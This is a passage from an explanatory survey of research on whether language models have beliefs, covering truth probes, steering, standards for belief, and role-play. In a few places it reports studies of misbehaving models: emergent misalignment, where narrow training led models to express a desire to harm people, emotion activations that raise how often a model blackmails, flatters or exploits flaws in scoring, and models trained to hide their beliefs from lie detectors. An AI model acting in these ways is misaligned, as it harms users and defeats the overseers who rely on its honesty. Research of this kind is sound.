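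Classifiers trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", were also at chance on negated translations, while the probes were 96% to 99% accurate. These results are the best evidence that a truth direction marks something more abstract than wording, likelihood or association, because each of those fails on at least one test.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction affects what the model outputs. To find where to intervene, they took a prompt ending with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those for the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations at the name of the city, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt made the model more likely to output "TRUE". Of these, they took the activations at the end of the statement to carry its truth value.

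For the main experiment, the prompt contained two Spanish translations labelled true or false and a third without a label. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of a false translation, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then measured how far the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved towards its usual value for true translations. Suppose that this difference is normally −0.8 for false translations and 0.8 for true ones, and the intervention raises it to 0.56 for a false one. The effect is then

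$$\frac{0.56 - (-0.8)}{0.8 - (-0.8)} = 0.85.$$

In LLaMA-2-13B, they found that adding a mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their negations to false translations had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true translations had an effect of 0.97. Directions found by logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe, classified translations about as accurately but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. So a model does not always rely on a direction that detects truth well. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same split between detecting and changing behaviour for deception, but the opposite split for flattery, where logistic regression was better at changing what the model did.

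The interventions are weaker evidence about truth than they appear. A mass-mean direction computed from the likely and unlikely pieces of text, which had no truth labels, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and leave it partly unexplained. But they changed activations only for affirmative translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95. Making a false translation look likely would then have much the same result as making it look true. Repeating the experiment with negated translations would distinguish an effect of truth from an effect of likelihood.

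### Changes with task, instructions and context

If there were a single mark of truth, a probe for it should work on any statement whose truth value the model has worked out. Poulis and colleagues tested this with nine tasks of increasing difficulty. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. For simple facts about cities, the scores were nearly perfect from the early layers on. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", they rose only in later layers, presumably because the model needs more steps to calculate than to remember.

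Counting was harder. One task used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on an easier two-city version scored only 0.57 on these. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the right answer, but along a different direction. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on two-operation sums scored less than 0.65. Here the model may not have computed the answer by the end of the sentence, which would leave nothing for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

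Instructions also affect the truth direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found directions for right answers to three sets of questions: school science, biology, and TruthfulQA, which contains many questions that invite common misconceptions. These directions were nearly perpendicular in two of the three models they compared and partly overlapped in the third.

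Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had models support or dispute a statement with and without a relevant background passage. For each condition, they subtracted the activation before a false reply from the activation before a true one, then measured the angle between the two resulting directions. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and much smaller in the middle ones, but never zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

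Relevant context should affect which statements a model treats as true, just as evidence should affect a person's beliefs, but irrelevant context should not. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that probes generally respond to supporting and contradicting sentences, but that irrelevant context often changes their output too. They also moved the activations for a premise along the direction they had found, which partly shifted the conclusion along the same direction. So the direction seems to play some part in the model's inferences, even though it also picks up things unrelated to truth.

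Models plausibly have a fairly general mark of correctness for facts that they can recall, but a fixed probe may fail to detect it when the task or the prompt changes. This is more plausible than the view that they have many local marks and no general one, because probes did well on new topics, at least for simple facts. All these 2026 experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better in larger models.

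### Whether activations hold more than the answers show

The probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues were more accurate than the models' own answers, and Armstrong and colleagues report a much larger gap. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then used the result to choose answers to new questions. On TruthfulQA, this method picked the right option 72% to 81% of the time. The option to which the model gave the highest probability was right only 29% to 40% of the time.

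Their first attempt shows how easily such a direction can mark the wrong thing. They took the activation for a question with its right answer and subtracted the activation for the same question with no answer. For Gemma-2-2B, the resulting direction was very consistent across questions, but using it to choose answers on the school science test gave only 28% accuracy, compared with 44% using the model's own probabilities. The direction marked the presence of an answer rather than its correctness. When they instead subtracted the activation for the question with a wrong answer, accuracy rose to 67%.

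The size of the gap on TruthfulQA is harder to interpret. The probability of an answer depends on its length and on how common its words are, as Azaria and Mitchell had warned, so it is a poor measure of how a model would answer a question. Fifty labelled questions may also be enough to learn the phrasing of that test's right answers, which would explain why the direction from the school science questions did not work on TruthfulQA. The advantage was smaller when the task was to decide whether a single answer was right, with a score of 0.69 against 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing.

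There is still good evidence that activations can contain a right answer that the output lacks, including Dingeto's experiment with models told to answer wrongly. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes also become less reliable when a model plays a character with false beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports the same problem when developers have trained a model to hide what it believes.

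### What the direction marks

The statement "Hanoi is in Poland" is false, and the model's activation at the full stop may mark it as false. Such a mark can itself be wrong if the activation marks a true statement as false. But what counts as wrong depends on what the mark represents.

Tests with negations and new topics make it unlikely that probes detect only likelihood or familiar wording, but these tests do not distinguish truth from general agreement. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have produced equally good results, such as being both true and easy to verify online, or being either true or asserted in textbooks. Marks and Tegmark accept that their experiments cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", because they used only simple and uncontroversial statements. This problem is difficult to avoid because researchers need labels they can be sure of, and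 they can usually be sure only when informed people agree.

Arithmetic partly separates truth from common opinion. Probably nobody has ever had an opinion about whether (37 + 15) − 4 is 48, so a probe that classifies that statement correctly is unlikely to be detecting common opinion. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on sums with one operation scored 0.96 on statements about cities. A probe trained on sums with two operations, like the one above, did poorly unless the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, in which case it also scored 0.96. But with that prompt the model is about to answer, so the activation may only indicate which answer it will give. The result for one-operation sums doesn't have this problem. It suggests that the same feature marks calculated and remembered truths, although that feature could still track what a competent person would accept if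 asked.

Another possibility is that truth probes detect what kind of text the model is processing. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on invented text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. They found signs of the same pattern in ordinary language models.

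This explains why a program that only predicts text would have a truth direction. It also suggests that the direction is useful to the program as a sign of how reliable the surrounding text is. In an encyclopedia, the statements that fit the text are the true ones, but in a flat-earth pamphlet, "The earth is flat" fits the text and is false. A researcher could separate truth from fit by putting the same statement into both kinds of text and comparing the activations. Irrelevant context changes what probes output, which suggests that the statement's activation along the truth direction would differ slightly between the two.

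A probe for what a model takes to be true also needs a different standard of success. Researchers usually score a probe by how well it matches the facts, and Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that their models were very likely to get right. But an accurate record of a person's beliefs includes the mistaken ones. Likewise, if a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the probe should classify that statement as true. The most informative statements are therefore the ones the model gets wrong, and a test made up of facts it knows well leaves them out.

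## Whether a model uses these states as beliefs

A researcher with a truth probe may find an activation that separates true statements from false ones, but if nothing later in the network relies on the difference, the network is not taking anything to be true. The activation is then like an accurate thermometer in a house whose heating runs on a timer. Anyone can read the thermometer to learn how cold the house is, but the heating comes on at six whatever the temperature. If the house had a thermostat instead, the cold itself would switch the heating on.

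The agent in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* sometimes acted badly even though its activations contained the information it needed. The gap narrowed after the agent wrote out some reasoning, although the probes' readings of its situation became less precise. Changes in whether the agent's explicit beliefs were correct accounted for only a small fraction of the times it revised its choice of action, so its revisions depended largely on something other than the decoded beliefs.

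However, a belief only has to influence behaviour to which its content is relevant. Harry's opinion of plaid ties doesn't affect how he drives. If a researcher alters an activation and the output stays the same, the content may have been irrelevant to the task, or the network may also hold the same information elsewhere.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling a state inside a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe depend on what people want. For example, an experimenter can ask someone for the probability $x$ that it will rain, and pay her $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it rains and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is $p$, she expects to receive

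$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)(1-x^2),$$

which is highest when $x = p$. With a degree of belief of 0.7, she expects 79 cents if she reports it honestly and only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. But a language model can't spend the money, and it is unclear that it would want to.

The accuracy standard requires the decoded states to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer, such as where well-known cities are, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. If a model reliably writes that Hanoi is in Vietnam, a direction along which "Hanoi is in Poland" counts as true doesn't explain its success. But accuracy is not enough, since Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers were accurate on affirmative statements but not on negated ones.

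Coherence means that the states should roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, and that the decoder should still work on sentences joined with words such as "and". If a decoder gives "Seven is larger than two" a probability of 0.9 and "Two is smaller than seven" a probability of 0.3, nobody can tell what the model believes about the two numbers. A researcher can test coherence without knowing the facts, just as she can know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd without knowing which. But because the test doesn't use the facts, many properties besides truth can pass it, as with contrast-consistent search. One example is being true in a carefully written novel.

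Uniformity requires the same decoder to work for cities, numbers, people and every other subject. Suppose a network marked truths about cities with high totals along some direction and truths about numbers with low ones. It would keep track of truth in both subjects, but it would fail this standard. The standard matters in practice because researchers most want to read a model's beliefs on questions where they don't know the answers themselves, and they can do so only if a decoder that works on familiar questions also works on new ones.

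The last standard, use, requires the model's output to depend on the state as it should depend on a belief. The thermometer fails this standard. Use is also the hardest standard to test, because what someone does depends on her aims as well as her beliefs. A model trying to inform people and one trying to deceive them both do better with true beliefs, but they give opposite answers.

Use isn't enough by itself either, because a state can drive behaviour without representing anything as true. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four standards to activations that represent emotions. Changing these activations changes how often a model blackmails people, flatters them or exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The activations therefore meet the standard of use, but the standard of accuracy has no direct analogue for them.

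Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, so that the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. "Helpful" partly means helpful to the researcher, so they would not count a state that played the role of belief inside a model if nobody could measure or interpret it. They also expect uniformity to become easier to satisfy as decoding methods improve, which means a state could start to count as a belief because someone built a better probe, even if the model had not changed.

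That is a sensible policy for deciding which descriptions of a model are worth using, but less so for deciding whether the model takes anything to be true. Someone who speaks a language that nobody else can translate still has beliefs. Uniformity is therefore better understood as a standard for decoders, and use as a standard for judging what the state does in the model.

### Whether beliefs have to be accurate

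Herrmann and Levinstein require beliefs to be accurate, but they don't require every belief to be true, since a belief is a state that can be mistaken. They compare the researcher with someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. She has to start with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and assume that the speaker is mostly right about them before she can find out that the speaker has strange views about monetary policy. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that interpretation has to start this way.

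They also consider requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of true. A developer controls what a model reads, so she could trick it into badly mistaken beliefs that were reasonable given its training. They reject this standard for most models because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet, and because reasonable errors don't explain a model's success. But they concede that it might suit models trained on specially prepared text.

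An invented example shows why the concession matters. A model learns geography from an atlas that gives the wrong country for 20 of its 100 cities, and it always gives the atlas's answer. Decoder A's output matches the atlas for all 100 cities. Decoder B's output is correct for every city, perhaps because it uses clues in the names.

| | The 80 cities the atlas gets right | The 20 cities it gets wrong | All 100 cities |
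|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of decoder A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy of decoder B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Decoder B is more accurate, but only decoder A reads off what the model takes to be true. Testing on the 80 easy cities can show that a decoder doesn't work at all, which is roughly what Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy for, but it can't settle the choice between A and B. For that, a researcher has to check which decoder's readings on the other 20 cities match what the model goes on to do. So accuracy on easy questions is good evidence that a decoder works, but it isn't part of what makes a state a belief.

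### Tests of the standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards. They trained linear probes on the activations of language models and on single attention heads, which work in parallel within a model's attention step and each weight earlier positions differently. Large models did well on accuracy. They also passed the test of use, because steering (pushing activations along a probe's direction while the model runs) reliably changed what they did. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied subjects found directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging.

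Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief. Their evidence is the most direct so far, because earlier experiments mostly tested one or two standards at a time. But a change in behaviour doesn't show that the state works as a belief, as the emotion experiments illustrate. And a direction fitted to many subjects at once may not be the one the model relies on in any of them.

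Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, give a reason to take the second worry seriously. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of sentence: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and descriptions of good and bad behaviour such as "I told the jury the correct information". A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

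This uniformity is impressive, but it may be excessive. The sentence about Frodo could be read as short for a true claim about a novel, but the label on the sentence about the jury records that the behaviour is good, not that anyone did it. A direction that covers all five kinds of sentence seems to mark whether a sentence is acceptable for its kind, which is not quite the same as whether the model takes it to be true.

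Ying and colleagues then separated general directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on all their subjects together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and so on. The first five directions worked across every subject. After removing four of them, they could still train accurate probes for a single subject, but those probes were close to chance on the other subjects. Steering along the specific directions made the model more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

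In this model, the most uniform direction did badly on use, and the directions that did better were not uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may track truth piecemeal, in which case it has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. A person's beliefs about cities and about sums may also depend on different parts of her brain, and nobody concludes from this that she has no beliefs.

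The evidence on coherence is similarly mixed. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in the probabilities that probes read from language models, even for carefully controlled factual statements. It recommends measuring how far a model departs from the laws of probability. People would also fail an exact test, but the result still makes it harder to regard a probe's output of 0.8 as the model's degree of belief. The paper treats such numbers only as estimates of how well the model's representations support a statement.

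Whether a model uses a state as a belief can also be tested through the model's behaviour. In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour could reveal much, because language models only produced text and did no long-term planning. Models now work as agents for hours at a time, so there is far more behaviour to examine. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) presents its method as a practical version of the use standard. The method elicits a model's beliefs in one conversation and its actions in another, so that the model can't simply act in line with what it has just written.

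Smolin and Wilder ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do in new cases. Their tests involve screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They find that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models. Such tests can support the claim that a model has beliefs, but they don't identify the activations responsible.

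### Premises and hypotheses

If a model takes a statement to be true, that should affect what else it takes to be true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tests this by pairing premises with hypotheses. Schouten and colleagues took some pairs from descriptions of pictures that the models could not see. A prompt might contain the description "Four children are playing in some water", marked as correct, followed by "The children are wet", also marked as correct. Other pairs came from school science. In one, the premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that it has winter in December, and the hypothesis was an answer to the question of when New York's days are shortest.

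They trained probes on three versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and on a fourth that had further training to follow instructions. They then changed the premise. Sometimes the prompt called it "incorrect", and sometimes they replaced it with an unrelated sentence or with random letters. Let $p(h)$ be the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone, $p(h; q^+)$ its probability after a premise that the prompt calls correct, and $p(h; q^-)$ its probability after the same premise called incorrect. The premise effect is

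$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h).$$

Two of the error scores, E1 and E2, measure how far random letters and unrelated sentences move the hypothesis, as a multiple of how far a relevant premise moves it. Both should be zero. For probes trained on hypotheses without premises, they were often close to 1, so nonsense such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" moved the hypothesis about as much as a relevant premise. Training the probes on prompts with premises reduced these errors, typically to between 0.4 and 0.8. The larger Llama model was not consistently better.

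The other two scores distinguish between a model that accepts the prompt's claim that a premise is incorrect and one that ignores the claim and relies on its own assessment of the premise.

$$E3 = \max\left\{\frac{p(h; q^-) - p(h)}{PE},\, 0\right\}, \qquad E4 = \left|\frac{p(h; q^-) - p(h; q^+)}{PE}\right|$$

Suppose a premise raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9 when the prompt calls the premise correct. The table shows the scores that different reactions to the word "incorrect" would produce.

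| Probability after the premise called incorrect | E3 | E4 | What the model seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Accepts the label |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Something in between |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | Ignores the label |

No model can score zero on both. The results below are average probabilities for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, from mass-mean probes trained with premises. Each result comes from the layer where its probe was most accurate.

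| | School science | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supported hypothesis, premise called correct | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Contradicted hypothesis, premise called correct | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Supported hypothesis, premise called incorrect | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Contradicted hypothesis, premise called incorrect | 0.49 | 0.23 |

On the science questions, labelling the premises incorrect removed nearly all of the difference between right and wrong answers, even though the premises were true and many of them had probably appeared in the model's training data. With logistic regression, some of the difference remained (0.60 against 0.40). On the pictures, the label had little effect, and the model's E4 score was correspondingly low.

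A low E4 is supposed to show that a model relies on its own assessment, but this model had no pictures to assess, so it can hardly have been doing that. It may have seemed to ignore the label because it mostly associated "water" with "wet", as a model does when it overlooks a "not". Or it may have taken "incorrect" to mean that some detail was wrong, since three children playing in water would be just as wet as four. The model followed the prompt in the cases where it could have had an opinion of its own. These scores are therefore poor evidence that it weighed the premises for itself.

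In its later layers, the version of OLMo trained to follow instructions departed further from the pattern of a model that relies on its own assessment. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions in the prompt as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. This resembles the Spinozan view that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it. But when a prompt says that fog is not made of water droplets and the model answers as though that were true, it may be supposing so only for the sake of the question.

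### Moving a premise

Rewording a prompt changes many things at once, so Schouten and colleagues also changed the activations directly. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, they took premises that the prompt called correct and shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it towards the false end of the probe's direction, in layers 8 to 14. They then measured the hypothesis's activation along the same direction. By this measure, hypotheses that the premises supported became less probable, and those the premises contradicted became more probable.

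The two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions, whereas both should have looked more false if the push had simply spread to later words. The change must therefore have passed through whatever the model had computed about how the premise and hypothesis were related. Marks and Tegmark's intervention had shown only that a truth direction affects whether a model labels a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". This intervention shows that the direction also affects how true other statements look, much as the secretary's discovery that it is raining affects what she thinks about the match.

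A person who judges that it is raining is ready to draw conclusions from it, and to give up those conclusions if she finds that it is dry. A state that affected only the answer to "Is it raining?" would be much less like a judgement.

However, the largest change was only about ten percentage points. In the same model, saying in words that the premises were incorrect lowered a mass-mean probe's average for supported science answers from 0.85 to 0.59. The direction therefore seems to carry only part of a premise's influence, and Schouten and colleagues describe it as one cause among others.

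### Steering answers and editing facts

Attempts to change what a model treats as true go back several years. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, a method for making a model's answers more truthful without further training. As Schouten and colleagues describe it, they found directions that correlate with truth and pushed activations along them while the model was writing:

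$$h' = h + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The models made fewer factual errors when pushed this way, which was early evidence that some truth directions affect what a model writes. The effect lasts only while the push continues. The push doesn't change the weights, so it is more like prompting a judgement than changing a standing belief.

Meng and colleagues edited models' weights, in the best-known case so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models are honest, cites their work as evidence that once a model has encoded a fact, it consistently recalls and uses it across prompts. It also reports that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions about what they believe.

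This description overstates how well a model uses edited facts. The edited model told people to go to Rome to visit the tower, but still didn't name it when asked about towers there. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would normally do both.

Researchers can also change a model's weights by training it on texts that assert a falsehood. *what happens when you train models on false facts* tests whether this training also changes related beliefs. For example, a model trained on texts saying that a new planet was discovered in 2025 should assign a higher probability to publishers updating astronomy textbooks in 2026. In these experiments, training on false facts also made true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe, so the training may damage the feature that researchers would use to check whether it had worked.

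### Causal role and commitment

An intervention can show that a model uses a state if other changes of the same size don't have the same effect. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) includes such a control. The researchers inserted a different belief into a model that gives recommendations, and checked whether its recommendation changed to the one the new belief implied. It often did, but only when the intervention was large. Inserting a random list of numbers barely changed the answers, so the content of the inserted belief mattered. A second model, trained differently, was less sensitive to the same interventions, but researchers who looked only at what they could decode might have said that both models had beliefs.

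The effect of steering can also depend on the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) steered a model along the same direction in an empty prompt and in the middle of a long conversation. The intervention had similar effects in both contexts on questions about consciousness, but opposite effects on questions about chakras. Someone who had tested the direction only in the empty prompt would have been wrong about its effect on the chakra questions in the conversation.

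Even a reliable effect doesn't show that the model is committed to the content. Schouten and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that used short stories in which a character may have a false belief. Linear probes could read from the model's activations both what was true in the story and what the character believed, and steering along the probes' directions improved the model's answers to questions about the stories. The model needs to use the character's belief to predict what the character will do, but it doesn't have to share that belief, just as a reader of *Othello* doesn't have to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful.

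Supposition causes the same difficulty. A novelist who supposes that Paris is the capital of Italy will put the Italian parliament there, and if she later picks a different capital, she will move the parliament too. Her supposition therefore affects her other thoughts in the way that Schouten and colleagues found for premises. It differs from a belief because it doesn't guide what she does outside the novel. When she books a trip to the real Italian parliament, she looks for flights to Rome.

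Researchers could look for the same difference in a model. They could put a premise inside a story, push the model's activations for that premise towards "true" or "false", and then ask one question about the story and another about the real world. If only the answer about the story changed, the direction they pushed along would mark what the model is treating as true for the moment. If both answers changed, and the model also acted on the change in an unrelated task, researchers would have much better reason to say that the model had come to believe the premise.

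## Whether a model takes to be true what it says

A language model will write that the Earth orbits the Sun when asked about the solar system, but it may well write that the Sun circles the Earth when asked to answer as Aristotle. The weights are the same both times, so it would be odd to treat both answers as expressions of what the model believes. An actor playing Aristotle also says things she thinks are false, but she has opinions of her own offstage. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has any.

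### Role-play and personas

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, hold that a language model has no voice of its own and that it is "role-play all the way down". A developer can turn a model into a chatbot by placing a hidden text before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such a character probably would. A user can get it to play a different character, such as a rejected lover, but neither that character nor the assistant is the model's real voice.

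People say false things because they believe them, because they want to deceive someone, or because they tend to make things up. Shanahan and colleagues think that only making things up applies literally to a chatbot. They imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and it says that France, the 2018 winners, are the reigning champions. On their account, the chatbot is playing a well-informed person from 2018, although its answer looks like an honest mistake. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) similarly recommends thinking of simple chatbots as simulating something with beliefs, not as having beliefs themselves.

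The game of twenty questions illustrates their view. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, then answers yes or no to each question. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if she makes it generate that last reply again, it sometimes names a different object, so it had never settled on one.

However, a model's answers to factual questions usually vary much less. Asked "What is the capital of France?" a hundred times, it will almost always write "Paris", whichever friendly character it is playing. Something in the weights fixes that answer, and the twenty questions example doesn't show that it isn't a belief. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing mainly about models trained only to predict text.

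Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to models with further training. On their account, a model first learns to simulate many personas, or characters it can answer as. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in novels.

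Their main evidence is how training generalises. Models that learn to write insecure code also start to express a desire to harm people. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment. On the persona selection model, the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, and someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad misbehaviour does not appear, presumably because the Assistant is then only following instructions.

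In another experiment, models that learned to use archaic names for birds started saying that the United States has 38 states. On this account, they gave that answer because training changed who they simulate. It doesn't have to mean that the models lost the correct number. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether the network has aims of its own apart from the Assistant's.

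### Whether the output is an assertion

A liar asserts something without believing it, so a model could in principle make assertions without having any beliefs. Some philosophers doubt that models can make assertions at all. According to *AI assertion*, anything that makes assertions must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and others must be able to sanction it for those outputs. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. The second is also a problem for chatbots. People can sanction a colleague who keeps getting things wrong by no longer trusting her, which she will probably mind, but it is not obvious what it would take to sanction a chatbot.

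Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating a chatbot as someone's proxy does not settle who is responsible for its speech acts. Responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* is even more sceptical, but accepts that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs.

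The usual argument for scepticism is that meaning something requires an intention to communicate. In the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis, a speaker intends her hearer to form a belief, and to do so partly because he recognises that intention. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, objects that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without such complicated intentions. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms, for instance by correcting a claim after a challenge, from owning a claim as a commitment one is accountable for. Language models respond to norms but do not own their claims, and Leighton thinks responding to norms is enough for them to take part in linguistic practice.

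But Leighton also holds that these models form no beliefs. Even if a chatbot makes assertions, it remains an open question whether it takes them to be true. Nor would a lack of assertions rule out beliefs, since a sleeping person has many beliefs and asserts nothing.

### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character they collected 120 false claims that the character would have accepted and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Since both sets are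 false, a probe that responds only to truth should score them alike unless playing the character changes what the model represents as true.

They induced the characters in four ways:

- A prompt described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without a name, preceded the conversation.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
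- Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It taught the model to prefer answers that fitted the description to its own out-of-character ones, and then trained it on descriptions of itself written as the character.

For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment. In Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of their two main models, the training raised the share of misaligned answers to open-ended questions from zero to 6%.

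The researchers used a truth probe trained on simple facts and put its scores on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score for a statement, and the other two terms are its average scores for false and true statements. So $z$ is 0 for an average false statement and 1 for an average true one. If the averages are −2 and 2, and training moves a claim's score from −1.6 to −1.4, then $z$ rises by 0.05, from 0.10 to 0.15.

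They also ran two tests of behaviour. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as though the model had already made it, then wrote "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether it stood by the claim. In the second test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
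|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning got the models to play their characters, since they identified themselves as the characters 98% of the time. But they usually gave up the characters' false beliefs under mild pressure, often while staying in character. Politeness may explain some of this, since the instructions for Darwin, for instance, called for modesty and hedging. It can't explain all of it, because the same models stood by 65% of the true claims that their characters would have accepted.

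The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. For the misaligned model, the shift was measured only on statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other two columns also cover many other falsehoods. The figure for character training also matches one that Sturgeon and colleagues describe elsewhere as a difference between accepted and rejected falsehoods at an earlier layer. In a fairer comparison, one Llama model received 7,049 answers in the style of Ada Lovelace and another received 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice. The first model had a shift of 0.17 and stood by 3% of its false claims, while the second had a shift of 0.44 and stood by 46%.

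Playing a character left some trace in the activations. Prompting lowered the probe's scores for both true and false statements, but less for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for those it would have rejected. Facts from other characters' lives produced about three-quarters of this effect in Llama, so much of it came from the historical setting. Character training went further and made Llama deny modern truths, such as those discovered after the character's death, 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

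### Where probe and behaviour disagree

Character training and emergent misalignment made Llama about equally stubborn, although the probe's reading shifted much less after character training. The misaligned models also stood by ordinary falsehoods, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", at high rates, though the probe's reading of such claims hardly moved. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the test partly measures a general rigidity. A model that has apparently just written something false may stick to it without representing it as true. But rigidity does not fully explain the results, since the misaligned Llama model stood by only 35% of true statements.

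The two measures agreed somewhat better for persona fine-tuning. Models stood by about 7% of the claims that scored one standard deviation below the average on the probe, and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it. The misaligned model showed no such relationship within categories of statement.

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for the probe readings and the test results together. They accept that the probe might track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in a text. They trained it on plain facts, whereas the characters' beliefs were plausible-sounding falsehoods. They also trained it on bare sentences but applied it to conversations. In Llama, the probe distinguished true from false statements in conversations at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The correlation between the probe's readings and standing by a claim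 comes from layer 30, so it deserves less weight than the other results.

### What a character believes and what is so

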